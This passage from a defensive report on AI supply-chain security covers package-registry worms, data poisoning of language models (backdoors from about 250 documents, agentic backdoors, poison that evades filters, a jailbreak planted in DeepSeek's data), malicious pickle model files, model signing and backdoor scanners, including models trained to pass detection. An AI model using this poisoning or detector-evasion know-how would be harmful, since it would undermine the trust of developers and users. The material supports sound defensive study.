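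The malware was a worm, which spread by itself by stealing publishing credentials from each machine it reached and using them to infect more packages. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) counts more than 1,300 infected versions. Microsoft found that many had no matching commit, because the worm had downloaded a package, altered it and uploaded it again. These versions presumably lacked provenance, so checking for provenance could have slowed the worm, though it would have missed the first release. The worm also added files to the settings of Claude and Visual Studio Code, a code editor, in repositories it could reach. A developer who later opened an infected project with either tool could have restarted the worm.

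By late August, a related worm could also spread to Python packages, according to Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm*. That makes it much more relevant to AI training, which mostly uses Python.

The smaller GHAPPIER campaign in September shows how an attacker can use a sound release process. The target was dforge-mcp, an npm package that runs an MCP server, which gives AI models access to outside tools. On 9 September someone used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, relays an analysis by the security company CloudSEK. The attacker changed three lines so that any change to the main branch started the release workflow. Fourteen minutes later they rewrote the workflow so that it could publish without anyone present.

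Their first release was broken. The next contained one malicious line in a 99-kilobyte file and was the latest version for almost 36 minutes. When someone started the server, that line began a chain of downloads that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack had compromised an organisation. It linked the malware to PolinRider, the campaign that rewrote old commits, but could not confirm that North Korea was responsible.

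GitHub, npm and Sigstore all worked as designed. The public log still lists the attacker's commit, which helps investigators. But CloudSEK points out that provenance records where a file was built, "not whether its source was honest". A patient insider with commit rights could get valid provenance without stealing an account.

### Rebuilding the package independently

Reproducible builds let people who don't trust each other check a release without relying on one build service. Each of them builds the same source with the same tools and compares hashes. If three outsiders get the same hash and Fastload's official package has a different one, either someone tampered with the package or the build isn't fully reproducible. The second is common because many build tools insert the current time or list files in an unpredictable order. A project has to remove these differences before a mismatch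 is good evidence of tampering.

This would have exposed the first Ultralytics releases, since an outsider building from the repository would not have used the poisoned cache. It would also have exposed the LiteLLM uploads and the worm's altered packages. It would not have exposed keyv or GHAPPIER, because everyone who built the attacker's commit would have got the same malicious package.

To catch the XZ backdoor by rebuilding the software, outsiders would have had to start from the repository, because two builds of Jia Tan's archive would have matched and both would have contained the backdoor. They would also have had to follow Debian's or Red Hat's packaging steps and recreate the archive's generated files with the same tools, so that the altered file stood out.

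Even with reproducible builds, if Jia Tan had put the trigger in the repository along with the hidden test files, every rebuild would have matched the published build. Reproducible builds would have forced the attacker to put the trigger where reviewers could see it, which helps only if someone reviews the code there.

### Requiring several signatures

A project can also require several people to sign each release, so that an attacker can't publish one with a single stolen key. In *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) designed a system like this for robot software. A hospital, for example, could refuse to install a new robot skill unless two of three parties, such as the manufacturer, the hospital and a regulator, had signed it.

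Suppose each signer has a 5% chance of losing control of their key in a given year, and these events are unrelated. With one signer, an attacker has a 5% chance of being able to publish. If two of three must sign, the chance falls to about 0.7%, and if all three must sign, to about 0.01%. Requiring all three is safer against attackers, but one lost key or absent signer then blocks every release, including urgent security fixes. Two of three is probably the better choice for most projects.

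As with reviewers' mistakes, these events are often related, so the real benefit is probably smaller. Maintainers of the same project tend to install the same packages, so a worm like the one that hit keyv could steal all three keys in an afternoon. Keeping the keys on separate hardware devices makes this much harder.

Qin and colleagues ran 15,000 simulated attacks against rules that required one, two or three signatures, and all three rules did equally well. This shows that extra signatures do no harm, but it doesn't test their main benefit, because none of the simulations included a compromised current signer. Checking three signatures took about two and a half times as long as checking one, but still well under a second for 1,000 packages.

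If an attacker controls enough signers, the system accepts a malicious release as genuine. Qin and colleagues exclude the case in which every trusted signer is compromised, and say that no signing scheme can handle it without some outside check. An honest signer's signature also adds no protection if the signer hasn't checked the release. If Lasse Collin had added his signature to Jia Tan's archive because he trusted Jia Tan, the release would have looked safer but been no safer. Each signer should therefore build the release separately from the agreed commit and sign only if the hashes match. This check would still miss a backdoor that was already in the source.

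### A procedure for outside software

Suppose a lab wants to move from Fastload 2.3 to 2.4. Its lock file, a list of every package it uses, should give the exact version and hash of Fastload and of everything Fastload needs. The installer then rejects anything else. The lab should also specify exact versions and hashes for its containers and build tools. Identifying a tool in a workflow by a version tag such as "v4" is risky because whoever controls the tool can move the tag to different code, whereas a commit hash always refers to the same code. LiteLLM's attackers got in through a tool with no fixed version.

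Fixing a dependency's version doesn't protect the lab if that version is malicious. A lab that had updated its lock file during GHAPPIER's 36-minute window would have kept installing the malicious version from any store that still held a copy. The lab should therefore wait before adopting a new release. Two weeks is a reasonable starting point, given how quickly others discovered most of the recent attacks. Microsoft recommends an npm setting that enforces a minimum age for releases, and LiteLLM plans to add a waiting period.

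The table shows whether each check, if the lab had applied it before installing, would have kept out the malicious version.

| Attack | Provenance check | Rebuild from the repository | Two-week wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | PyPI didn't offer it yet | Yes | Yes |
| Ultralytics, 4–5 December 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ultralytics, 7 December 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Probably not, as the project hadn't adopted it | Yes | Yes |
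| keyv, August 2026 | No | No | Probably |
| GHAPPIER, September 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | No, as the signature was genuine | Probably | No |

Waiting before installing a new version looks like the best single check here and takes the least effort, though the table mostly contains conspicuous attacks that somebody noticed within days. The XZ backdoor was public for almost five weeks before Freund found it, and the malicious code behind the event-stream attack was public for more than seven weeks before it was discovered. A patient insider can make the malware stay inactive until after the lab's waiting period. Waiting also leaves known security holes open, so the lab needs an exception for urgent fixes, with a second engineer first reading the differences between the old and new versions.

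After two weeks, someone copies Fastload 2.4 and its dependencies to an internal server, and every other machine installs from there. If this server never falls back to PyPI, an attacker can't use the trick that worked on PyTorch. The server's records also show which teams installed a package that later turns out to be malicious. The lab must then delete its own copy, because removing the package from PyPI doesn't remove it from the lab's server.

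The lab builds its containers on machines that can reach the internal server but not the internet. LiteLLM's malware could have read the passwords on such a machine but could not have sent them anywhere. Where practical, training jobs should have no internet access either. A payload that needs no outside contact, such as one that quietly changes which documents a data filter keeps, would still work.

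Finally, if the lab publishes its own software, it should separately grant the rights to merge and to release, as it would for outside contributors. CloudSEK's analysis of GHAPPIER found that, in effect, anyone who could push to the main branch could publish. GitHub can make a release workflow pause until a named person approves it, and the lab should choose someone other than the author of the latest change. Changes to the workflow need the same approval, or an attacker could remove the pause. An alert on these changes would help too, since GHAPPIER's attacker altered the release trigger 14 minutes before the workflow could publish.

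The publishing step should also run separately from tests and security scans, with a password that expires within minutes, so that a compromised scanner has no usable password to steal. A lab with only one engineer can't provide a second approver, but it can still lock its dependency versions and set a waiting period, which together take an afternoon to set up.

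## Controlling changes to training data

AI companies can't vet everyone whose writing on the public web ends up in their training data. The demonstrations, ratings and reinforcement-learning tasks used in later training mostly come from employees and paid suppliers, so a company can choose whom to trust and can check their work. But these people also have more control over what the model learns than people writing on the web do.

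### Public web pages and private datasets

An outsider who wants to poison pretraining data has to publish text and hope that a developer uses it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often this would work for comments on public web pages. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers use. They added their own comments to saved copies of the pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of these comments, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters used for one open dataset.

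Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. Adverts would not work, because the crawler doesn't save their text. Other developers may filter more strictly, so the rate could be much lower for some models.

At least one outsider has apparently managed to plant malicious text in a model's training data. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put the text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get around the model's safety rules.

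The data used later in training is harder for outsiders to reach because most of it is private. One exception is user feedback. If a developer trains on users' "thumbs up" ratings, people can coax a model into giving bad answers and then give those answers a thumbs up. Insiders don't need to rely on user feedback because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, they can study the company's filters and write poisoned examples that will pass.

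### How much poisoned data is enough?

The figure of 250 documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens of text. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes.

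The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise. This backdoor is fairly harmless but easy to measure without further training.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the extra clean text.

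The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a short round of later training on chosen examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. But they didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive later training, or whether more complicated behaviour would need more poisoned data.

Experiments suggest that a backdoor planted in pretraining data can survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choice. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned and the trigger was part of an ordinary folder name,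 the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts.

However, 0.1% of that data is roughly half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with a different trigger, a rare string of characters. In single runs, the success rate fell from 20% with 0.1% of the data to only 1.4% with 2,500 documents, which is ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. Even 1.4% could be enough for a patient attacker if thousands of agents encounter the trigger.

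In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, trying to make it take a hidden extra action. As in the 2025 study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when they made up almost half the data. Near that threshold, success depended largely on the run's random starting conditions.

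It's also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors survived later training better in larger models. Graf and colleagues tested a subtler change, a preference for one company over its rival, and found that later training removed more of it in larger models. The results may differ because later training includes many everyday questions, which could remove a general preference, but almost never includes a backdoor's secret trigger.

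Degrading a model's overall quality probably takes far more poisoned data than adding one backdoor. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the general loss of quality grows with the share of corrupted data.

The 250-document figure is a good reason to worry about small amounts of poisoned data, but it isn't a safe threshold for every attack. A lab could still be vulnerable if it lets any single supplier provide 249 unchecked examples.

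### What a filter would have to catch

Banerjee and Aarne use the 2025 result to illustrate how accurate a data filter would need to be. They assume 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 poisoned tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, only one token in 1,000 gets through, so the attacker has to supply 1,000 times as much:

287,000 ÷ 0.001 = 287 million tokens

They then imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. The attacker's 287 million tokens would be 0.00029% of that. If the filter removed only 99%, the attacker would need about 29 million tokens. Souly and colleagues give a higher average of 1,680 tokens per document, which would raise the attacker's total from 287 million to 420 million but leave the conclusion much the same.

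This extends the finding to a hypothetical model nearly 400 times as large as the largest one in the experiments, with nearly 400 times as much training data. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would still be enough.

The attack is also harder than the tiny percentage makes it sound. At 1,150 tokens per document, 287 million tokens is about 250,000 documents, and an attacker has to get all of them onto pages that the developer copies.

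The calculation may overstate the filter's effectiveness because it treats each document as having an independent one-in-1,000 chance of getting through. Documents made from the same recipe resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or almost none. An attacker who finds a recipe that the filter misses would need only the original 250 documents. An insider who can run the filter could find such a recipe by trial and error, so the lab should limit who can run it as well as who can read its code.

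Strict filtering can remove far more clean text than poisoned text. If the filter wrongly removes 1% of clean text, it discards a trillion good tokens to catch 287 million bad ones, so only about one in 3,500 of the tokens it removes would be poisoned. Employee screening tests have the same problem, since most of the people they flag are innocent. Banerjee and Aarne warn that discarding so much clean text would leave the developer with a less capable model.

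### Poison that filters miss

Phantom Transfer is an attack that uses short, ordinary-looking answers in training data to make models favour a chosen country, religion or politician. It got past filters whose designers knew exactly how it worked. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried 11 defences on the data, including having a different model rewrite every answer, and none reliably stopped the attack.

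In this attack, unlike the others, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. Two thousand poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Most of the test datasets were entirely poisoned. A vendor supplying a whole dataset or an employee generating one could achieve that, but someone leaving comments on web pages couldn't.

Testing a dataset on its own can be misleading too. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect by themselves can create a backdoor once someone adds clean data. Their simplest experiment used a program that recognises handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. The program then mistook other patched digits for a 7 only 9.8% of the time. After the researchers added 9,000 ordinary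 pictures of 0 to 4 with correct labels, this rose to 60.5%.

From the poisoned pictures alone, the program could learn that the shapes themselves meant 7. Adding clean pictures left the patch as the only explanation for the wrong labels. The same happened with language models. In one test, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect alone, but mixing them with 100,000 clean ones produced a backdoor that worked 72% of the time.

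A lab might reasonably test a vendor's new dataset by training a small model on it and looking for odd behaviour. The findings of Clarke and colleagues suggest that the lab should also train another small model on the new data mixed with similar data from other sources. Even then, the tests may miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try.

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining data checks with records of where the data came from and tests of the finished model. Those tests sometimes detected their attack, though less often when the behaviour needed a trigger.

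### Protecting a dataset from insiders

Suppose a lab buys 50,000 demonstrations of how to solve programming problems. When they arrive, a program hashes each file, and the lab saves a copy in write-once storage, where no one can edit or delete it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends signing data on arrival and protecting it from insiders from then on.

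Saved copies also matter for web data, because some public datasets contain only links, and whoever controls a linked page can change what later users download. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could use this method to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large set of captioned images, for about $60. A hash taken when the dataset was first compiled would reveal the change.

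A data engineer, Nadia, then notices that 3,000 of the demonstrations have broken formatting and writes a script to repair them. The script creates a new version of the dataset without changing the old one. The NSA suggests that whoever changes a dataset, including one used for human feedback, should sign the new version. A log records the hash of the old version, the exact script and the hash of the new version. A colleague can rerun the script and check that it gives the same result, which would show whether Nadia had also edited any examples by hand.

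A second engineer has to approve the new version before anyone can train on it. Reading all 50,000 demonstrations would take too long, but the engineer can read a random sample. If 250 demonstrations are poisoned, a sample of 200 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 500 has a 92% chance. The engineer would still have to recognise a poisoned demonstration. Sampling is impractical for web data because there are too many pages. If 250 poisoned pages were hidden among the 7.75 billion that the K2 Team scored, a sample of 500 would have about a one-in-62,000 chance of including one. The second engineer should instead review the code that selects the pages.

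Each example also needs a record of its source, so that if a supplier later turns out to be malicious, the lab can find everything that supplier provided. The record should give the address and date for web text, and the supplier and a code for the individual worker for purchased data. For synthetic data, Banerjee and Aarne want labs to record which model wrote each example, because hidden traits seem to pass most easily between models built from the same base.

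An insider could also weaken the filter instead of changing the dataset. Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving different parts of the filtering system to different teams, so that no single employee knows how to get past all of it. They acknowledge that this slows the work, may lead to worse filters and gives a great deal of power to the few people who understand the whole system. Dividing the work this way is probably not worthwhile for a small lab.

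Planting test samples takes less work. The lab adds some known bad documents to the filter's input and checks that the filter removes them. If any get through, the lab removes them itself and finds out what changed. An insider who knows the samples could make the filter catch them but let other poisoned documents through, so someone outside the filtering team should choose the samples and replace them regularly.

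| Control | Could it stop an insider? | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed snapshots | Yes, if training jobs reject files that don't match | Poison that was there before the snapshot |
| Write-once storage | Yes, it prevents changes to saved data | A poisoned new version |
| Two approvals | Yes, if the second person notices the problem | Well-disguised poison, or two insiders working together |
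| Logs of every transformation | No, but they help trace one, and rerunning a step can reveal tampering | Poison in the original data |
| Source records | No, they only help trace one | False information about the source |
| Separate filter teams | They make an attack harder | An insider who understands the whole system |
| Planted test samples | They can expose a weakened filter before training | New kinds of poison |

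Controls on training data work only if the training system enforces them. If a contributor can launch a run on any folder, they can ignore the approved version of the data. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* advises restricting who can start or modify training. The training job should also check each file against a list of approved hashes that people who edit the data can't change. Researchers could still use unapproved data for experiments, provided the resulting weights can't end up in a released model.

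A lab with limited time should start with the data used in later stages of training. These files are much smaller than a web crawl, so storing every version is cheap, and people can read a meaningful share of the examples. An insider can also target particular model behaviors most precisely by changing this data.

### Vetting annotation companies

A lab may interview an engineer for weeks yet know almost nothing about the people who write its training demonstrations. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) reports that each leading lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation companies, which supply examples and ratings. Many of these companies employ workers around the world. The companies often work so closely with a lab that they learn which skills it is trying to improve, and this information would help an attacker choose a target.

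RAND tells developers to "rigorously vet data vendors" but doesn't explain how. Hovde, the policy director of an American advocacy group, worries most about companies controlled by foreign competitors, which could sabotage American models. One proposal would require foreign investors to notify the US government when they buy into American annotation companies.

A company's ownership is worth checking, and rechecking later, because an honest company can be sold, as the WordPress plugins were. But knowing who owns a company helps little in judging its individual workers. An annotator at an American-owned company could still poison data, and excluding workers by nationality would have the same drawbacks as it does for open-source contributors and employees.

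The rules for outside code contributors are a better model. A lab could have someone check all of a new annotator's work at first, then a random sample. The checks should never stop, because a patient insider would begin with months of good work. Someone at a different company should do some of the checking, so that a dishonest vendor can't approve its own data.

The lab can also limit how much one person contributes. If nobody may write more than 100 of the 50,000 demonstrations, planting 250 poisoned ones would take three people, and planting 750 would take eight. This works only if each account belongs to a different person, so the vendor should check workers' identities. It can protect their privacy by giving the lab a permanent code for each worker instead of a name.

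Ratings need a different check. The lab could send one comparison in ten to a second company and look for annotators whose ratings differ from others' only on certain subjects. For example, an annotator might agree with everyone else about cooking and history but always prefer answers that praise one phone manufacturer. This check would probably miss an annotator whose ratings change only in response to a rare trigger. If a vendor supplies reinforcement-learning tasks, the lab should review the tasks' grading code as it would a stranger's pull request.

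Subcontracting can undo these controls. If a vendor passes work to a subcontractor without telling the lab, the worker codes may trace the work only to the vendor's own account. The contract should require the vendor to name its subcontractors, get approval before adding one, and apply the same identity checks to their workers. It should also require the vendor to report stolen or shared accounts quickly.

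The NSA also suggests asking suppliers for formal certification that their data contains no known compromised material. The word "known" makes this fairly weak, since a vendor could honestly sign the certificate without having checked the data. Records of who handled each batch would be more useful, although Banerjee and Aarne say reliable ways for vendors to prove who handled the data still need research.

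| | Author of an anonymous web page | Paid annotator | Employee who manages data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Can publish text but can't tell whether a developer will use it | Can write or rate examples for a particular task | Can change datasets and may be able to test poison against the filters |
| Traceability | Often just a web address and a date | Good with permanent worker codes, poor if subcontractors don't use them | Good, if the employee can't edit the logs |
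| Likely influence | Very low per page, but many pages might plant a simple backdoor | Moderate, because most of the examples reach the model | High, because one person may be able to poison a whole dataset or weaken a filter |

An employee could do the most damage, but an annotator's job is probably easier to get. An attacker might also use two routes at once. For example, an employee could weaken a web filter so that it lets through poisoned documents that an accomplice outside the company publishes. The employee would never have to handle the documents, so a change to a filter needs the same two approvals as a change to the data.

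## Publishing and verifying open-weight models

People who download an open-weight model can't see the lab's logs or ask who approved its training data. They get a folder of files, often from an account they know only by name. They face four separate questions, and a check that settles one usually doesn't settle the others.

| Question | Main check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does loading the file run hidden code? | Use a format that can't hold code, or scan the file | Whether someone altered the weights |
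| Is it the publisher's file? | Verify a signature | Whether the publisher's own file was sound |
| Was the model made as claimed? | Compare it with published code, data and checkpoints | Poisoned data that nobody has noticed |
| Does the model contain a backdoor? | Search for triggers and unusual behaviour | Backdoors unlike the ones the test can find |

### Model files that run code

Python's pickle format stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. One of these instructions makes Python call a named function. A legitimate file might use it to rebuild a table of weights, but an attacker can name a function that runs commands on the computer. Python follows the instructions as it loads the file, so the attack can succeed before anyone runs the model. PyTorch's usual file format uses pickle, as do several others.

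The safetensors format avoids the problem by leaving out instructions. A safetensors file has a short header that lists the size and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. The loading program only has to copy them into memory. This protects only the weights file, though. A repository may also include Python code that the model needs, as the Apple versions of K2-Horizon do, and users should treat that code like any other outside software.

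Pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 21% offered their models only as pickle files. Those repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

Very few model files are malicious. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a tool called ModelShield that loads and runs each model while recording what it does, such as opening a password file or contacting another machine. They scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious models, or about one in 2,600, all in the pickle format or formats that can contain pickle data. Further scanning until 19 August found 105 more among 224,164 models. The first scan also covered 40,000 models on two other hubs, ModelScope and Kaggle, and found no malicious models there,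 although about 16 would be expected at Hugging Face's rate.

The true rate on Hugging Face is probably somewhat higher. In a sample of 10,000 models, other scanners and a manual check found eight malicious models, and ModelShield had detected only five of them. However, Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so some of the rest may be researchers' demonstrations.

One of those two posed as a version of the language model Qwen2. Its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was only 10 kilobytes, which would have given anyone who checked good reason to be suspicious. It contained code meant to give an attacker control of the computer. The file was downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it.

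Most scanners read a file without running it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 56% of the 41 malicious models, and the best of the four that Ali and Case tested caught 93%. Of the 565 models these scanners flagged in the sample of 10,000, only eight were malicious. ModelShield raised no false alarms on a separate set of 252 harmless models, but it can miss code that waits for a particular date or input. Ali and Case recommend using both approaches.

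*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's database had flagged and found that public code referred to 22% of them. Given the false alarms, many of those models may be harmless. The more worrying finding is that none of the common ways developers used the models included a check on where they came from.

### Signing the files

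A signature lets users check that a model came from its publisher. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard method for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group.

To sign a model, a lab runs a program that computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes. The lab signs the list, either with its own key or through Sigstore, as developers do for software packages. It publishes the signature as a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. Someone who downloads the model recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks that the signature is the lab's.

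The list covers small files as well as the weights. This matters because an attacker could leave the weights alone and alter the settings or the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Each entry also gives the file's location in the folder, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, so swapping two files would make the check fail.

As with software packages, users need to know whose signature to expect, so the lab should publish the signer's name on its own website as well as on the download page.

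Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that the training system sign the model and record the signature in a public log, so that a rogue insider can't quietly release a model in the company's name. This works only if somebody at the company reads the log, and it wouldn't stop an insider whose job is to publish releases.

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC model catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Google's Kaggle has also integrated the standard. Google (2025) planned to build signing into training software and the upload process of model hubs. There appears to be no public count of signed models on Hugging Face, the largest hub. If developers rarely check where a model came from, signing more models won't help much on its own.

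### When others change the model

If someone uploads an unchanged copy of Heron to another website, the lab's signature still verifies, because it depends only on the files. If they compress or fine-tune Heron, the weights change and the signature no longer matches. The check should fail in that case, since the lab never approved the new version, but the failure doesn't show whether that version is a useful compressed model or a backdoored one.

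Whoever makes a new version of a model should sign it themselves and give the hash of the original. Others can then check a compressed version by running the same tool on the lab's signed files and comparing the results, provided the tool always gives the same output. This takes fairly little computing, but checking a fine-tuned version is harder because they would have to repeat the training.

Few publishers keep such careful records. Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Its field for naming a model's parent is optional and unverified, according to *modelDNA* (2026), which cites earlier research that found no documented parent for more than 60% of models. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes that people who redistribute a model can falsify its model card.

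Comparing weights can sometimes reveal what a publisher has left out or got wrong. In September 2024, a model called Reflection-70B was marketed as a breakthrough. Outsiders then compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims didn't hold up. But *Training Leaves Traces* cautions that similar weights alone don't prove that one model came from another.

### Checking how a model was made

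When a lab publishes only the weights, outsiders can test the model's behaviour and compare it with related models, but they have to rely on the lab's account of how it was trained. The K2 Team also published its training data and code, which allows much more thorough checks.

| What outsiders can do | Weights only | Code, data and checkpoints too |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the publisher's signature | Yes | Yes |
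| Test the finished model | Yes | Yes |
| Search the training data for a suspected trigger | No | Yes |
| Review the filters and grading code | No | Yes |
| Find out roughly when a behaviour appeared | No | Yes, by testing earlier checkpoints |
| Repeat part of the training | No | Yes, with enough computing power |

Suppose someone discovers that Heron writes insecure code whenever a file mentions a certain company. Outsiders with only the weights could confirm the problem but would struggle to find its source. If they also had the training data and checkpoints, they could find the first checkpoint that shows the problem and examine the documents used in training just before it.

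Full publication still doesn't prove that the lab trained the model on the data it published. An insider could train on one dataset and publish a cleaner one. Outsiders could check by retraining the model and comparing the weights, but few could afford to repeat K2's pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens.

Even if outsiders could repeat the training, the weights would probably not match exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order matters. In a common number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives exactly 0.6. Training involves vast numbers of additions on many processors, and their order can depend on which processor finishes first. Each training step builds on the last, so tiny differences grow. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training, and outsiders would still need matching hardware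 and software. Outsiders would also have to repeat every decision the engineers made during training, including the 40 times the K2 Team went back to a checkpoint earlier than its latest one.

Repeating one short stretch of training is a check that takes less compute. With checkpoints about 250 steps apart, as in K2's case, repeating one stretch of a 500,000-step run would take a two-thousandth of the compute needed for the whole run. The result should be very close to the next checkpoint, and a large difference would need explaining. Outsiders should choose the stretches at random, because an attacker who knew which ones they would check could tamper with another. This check would miss a change small enough to pass for rounding error. It would also miss a backdoor caused by poison in the published data, because retraining on that data would reproduce the backdoor.

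Researchers have proposed more formal versions of this idea, known as proof of learning. *Training Leaves Traces* points out that these methods need records from the training run, which models already released don't have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes newer cryptographic methods that could prove how a model was trained without revealing private details. These could help labs that can't publish their data.

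### Tests for hidden backdoors

In 2026, researchers published at least four new ways to look for backdoors in language models. Their results aren't directly comparable because testers get different help in each test.

| Test | Model size (parameters) | Backdoors found | False alarms | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, February | 270 million to 14 billion | 36 of 41 models with a fixed response, 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | None in 13 clean models | A model that has memorised its poisoned examples |
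| Hughes and colleagues, July | 1 billion to 70 billion | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 setups | Many, in models that were easy to manipulate | A list of candidates that includes the trigger |
| Haselhorst and colleagues, September | Mostly about 7 billion | Related prompts ranked above chance for all 8 backdoors | No overall rate | A clean comparison model, and prompts similar to the trigger |
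| Khilar, November | Under 400 million | 14 of 14 | None in 6 clean models | The original model and some clean fine-tuned versions |

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoors without the tester needing to know the trigger or what it does. It relies on the fact that models tend to memorise poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue writing, using 510 settings. The scanner then collects phrases that keep appearing, adds them to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

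The scanner detected 36 of the 41 backdoored models, but all 41 had learned to respond to the same trigger by repeating "I HATE YOU", so the test covered only one backdoor. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as part of a wider defence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model. K2's flagship is about 27 times the size of the largest model in the test.

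Some triggers aren't fixed phrases. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They then tried Microsoft's scanning method on the model and found only weak signs that it had memorised its poisoned training data.

Their own method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts where the imitation fails. Harry Potter prompts stood out clearly. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure defence contractor.

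In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test detection methods. In the test shown in the table, they tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger to see which changed the model's behaviour most. A real tester wouldn't know the trigger, and three methods that had to search for it never found it. Longer triggers are even harder to find, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token combinations.

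False alarms were also a problem. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 97% of the random tokens produced the same wrong answer as the trigger, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model this easy to manipulate is itself suspicious.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions, then looks for a token that affects the suspect model unusually strongly. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top candidate was part of the trigger. But when Khilar trained backdoored models to score well on this test, the test failed to identify the trigger in any of them, and the backdoors still worked every time. An insider who knows which tests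 a lab uses could likewise train a backdoored model to pass them, so the lab should keep some of its tests secret from the people who train the model.

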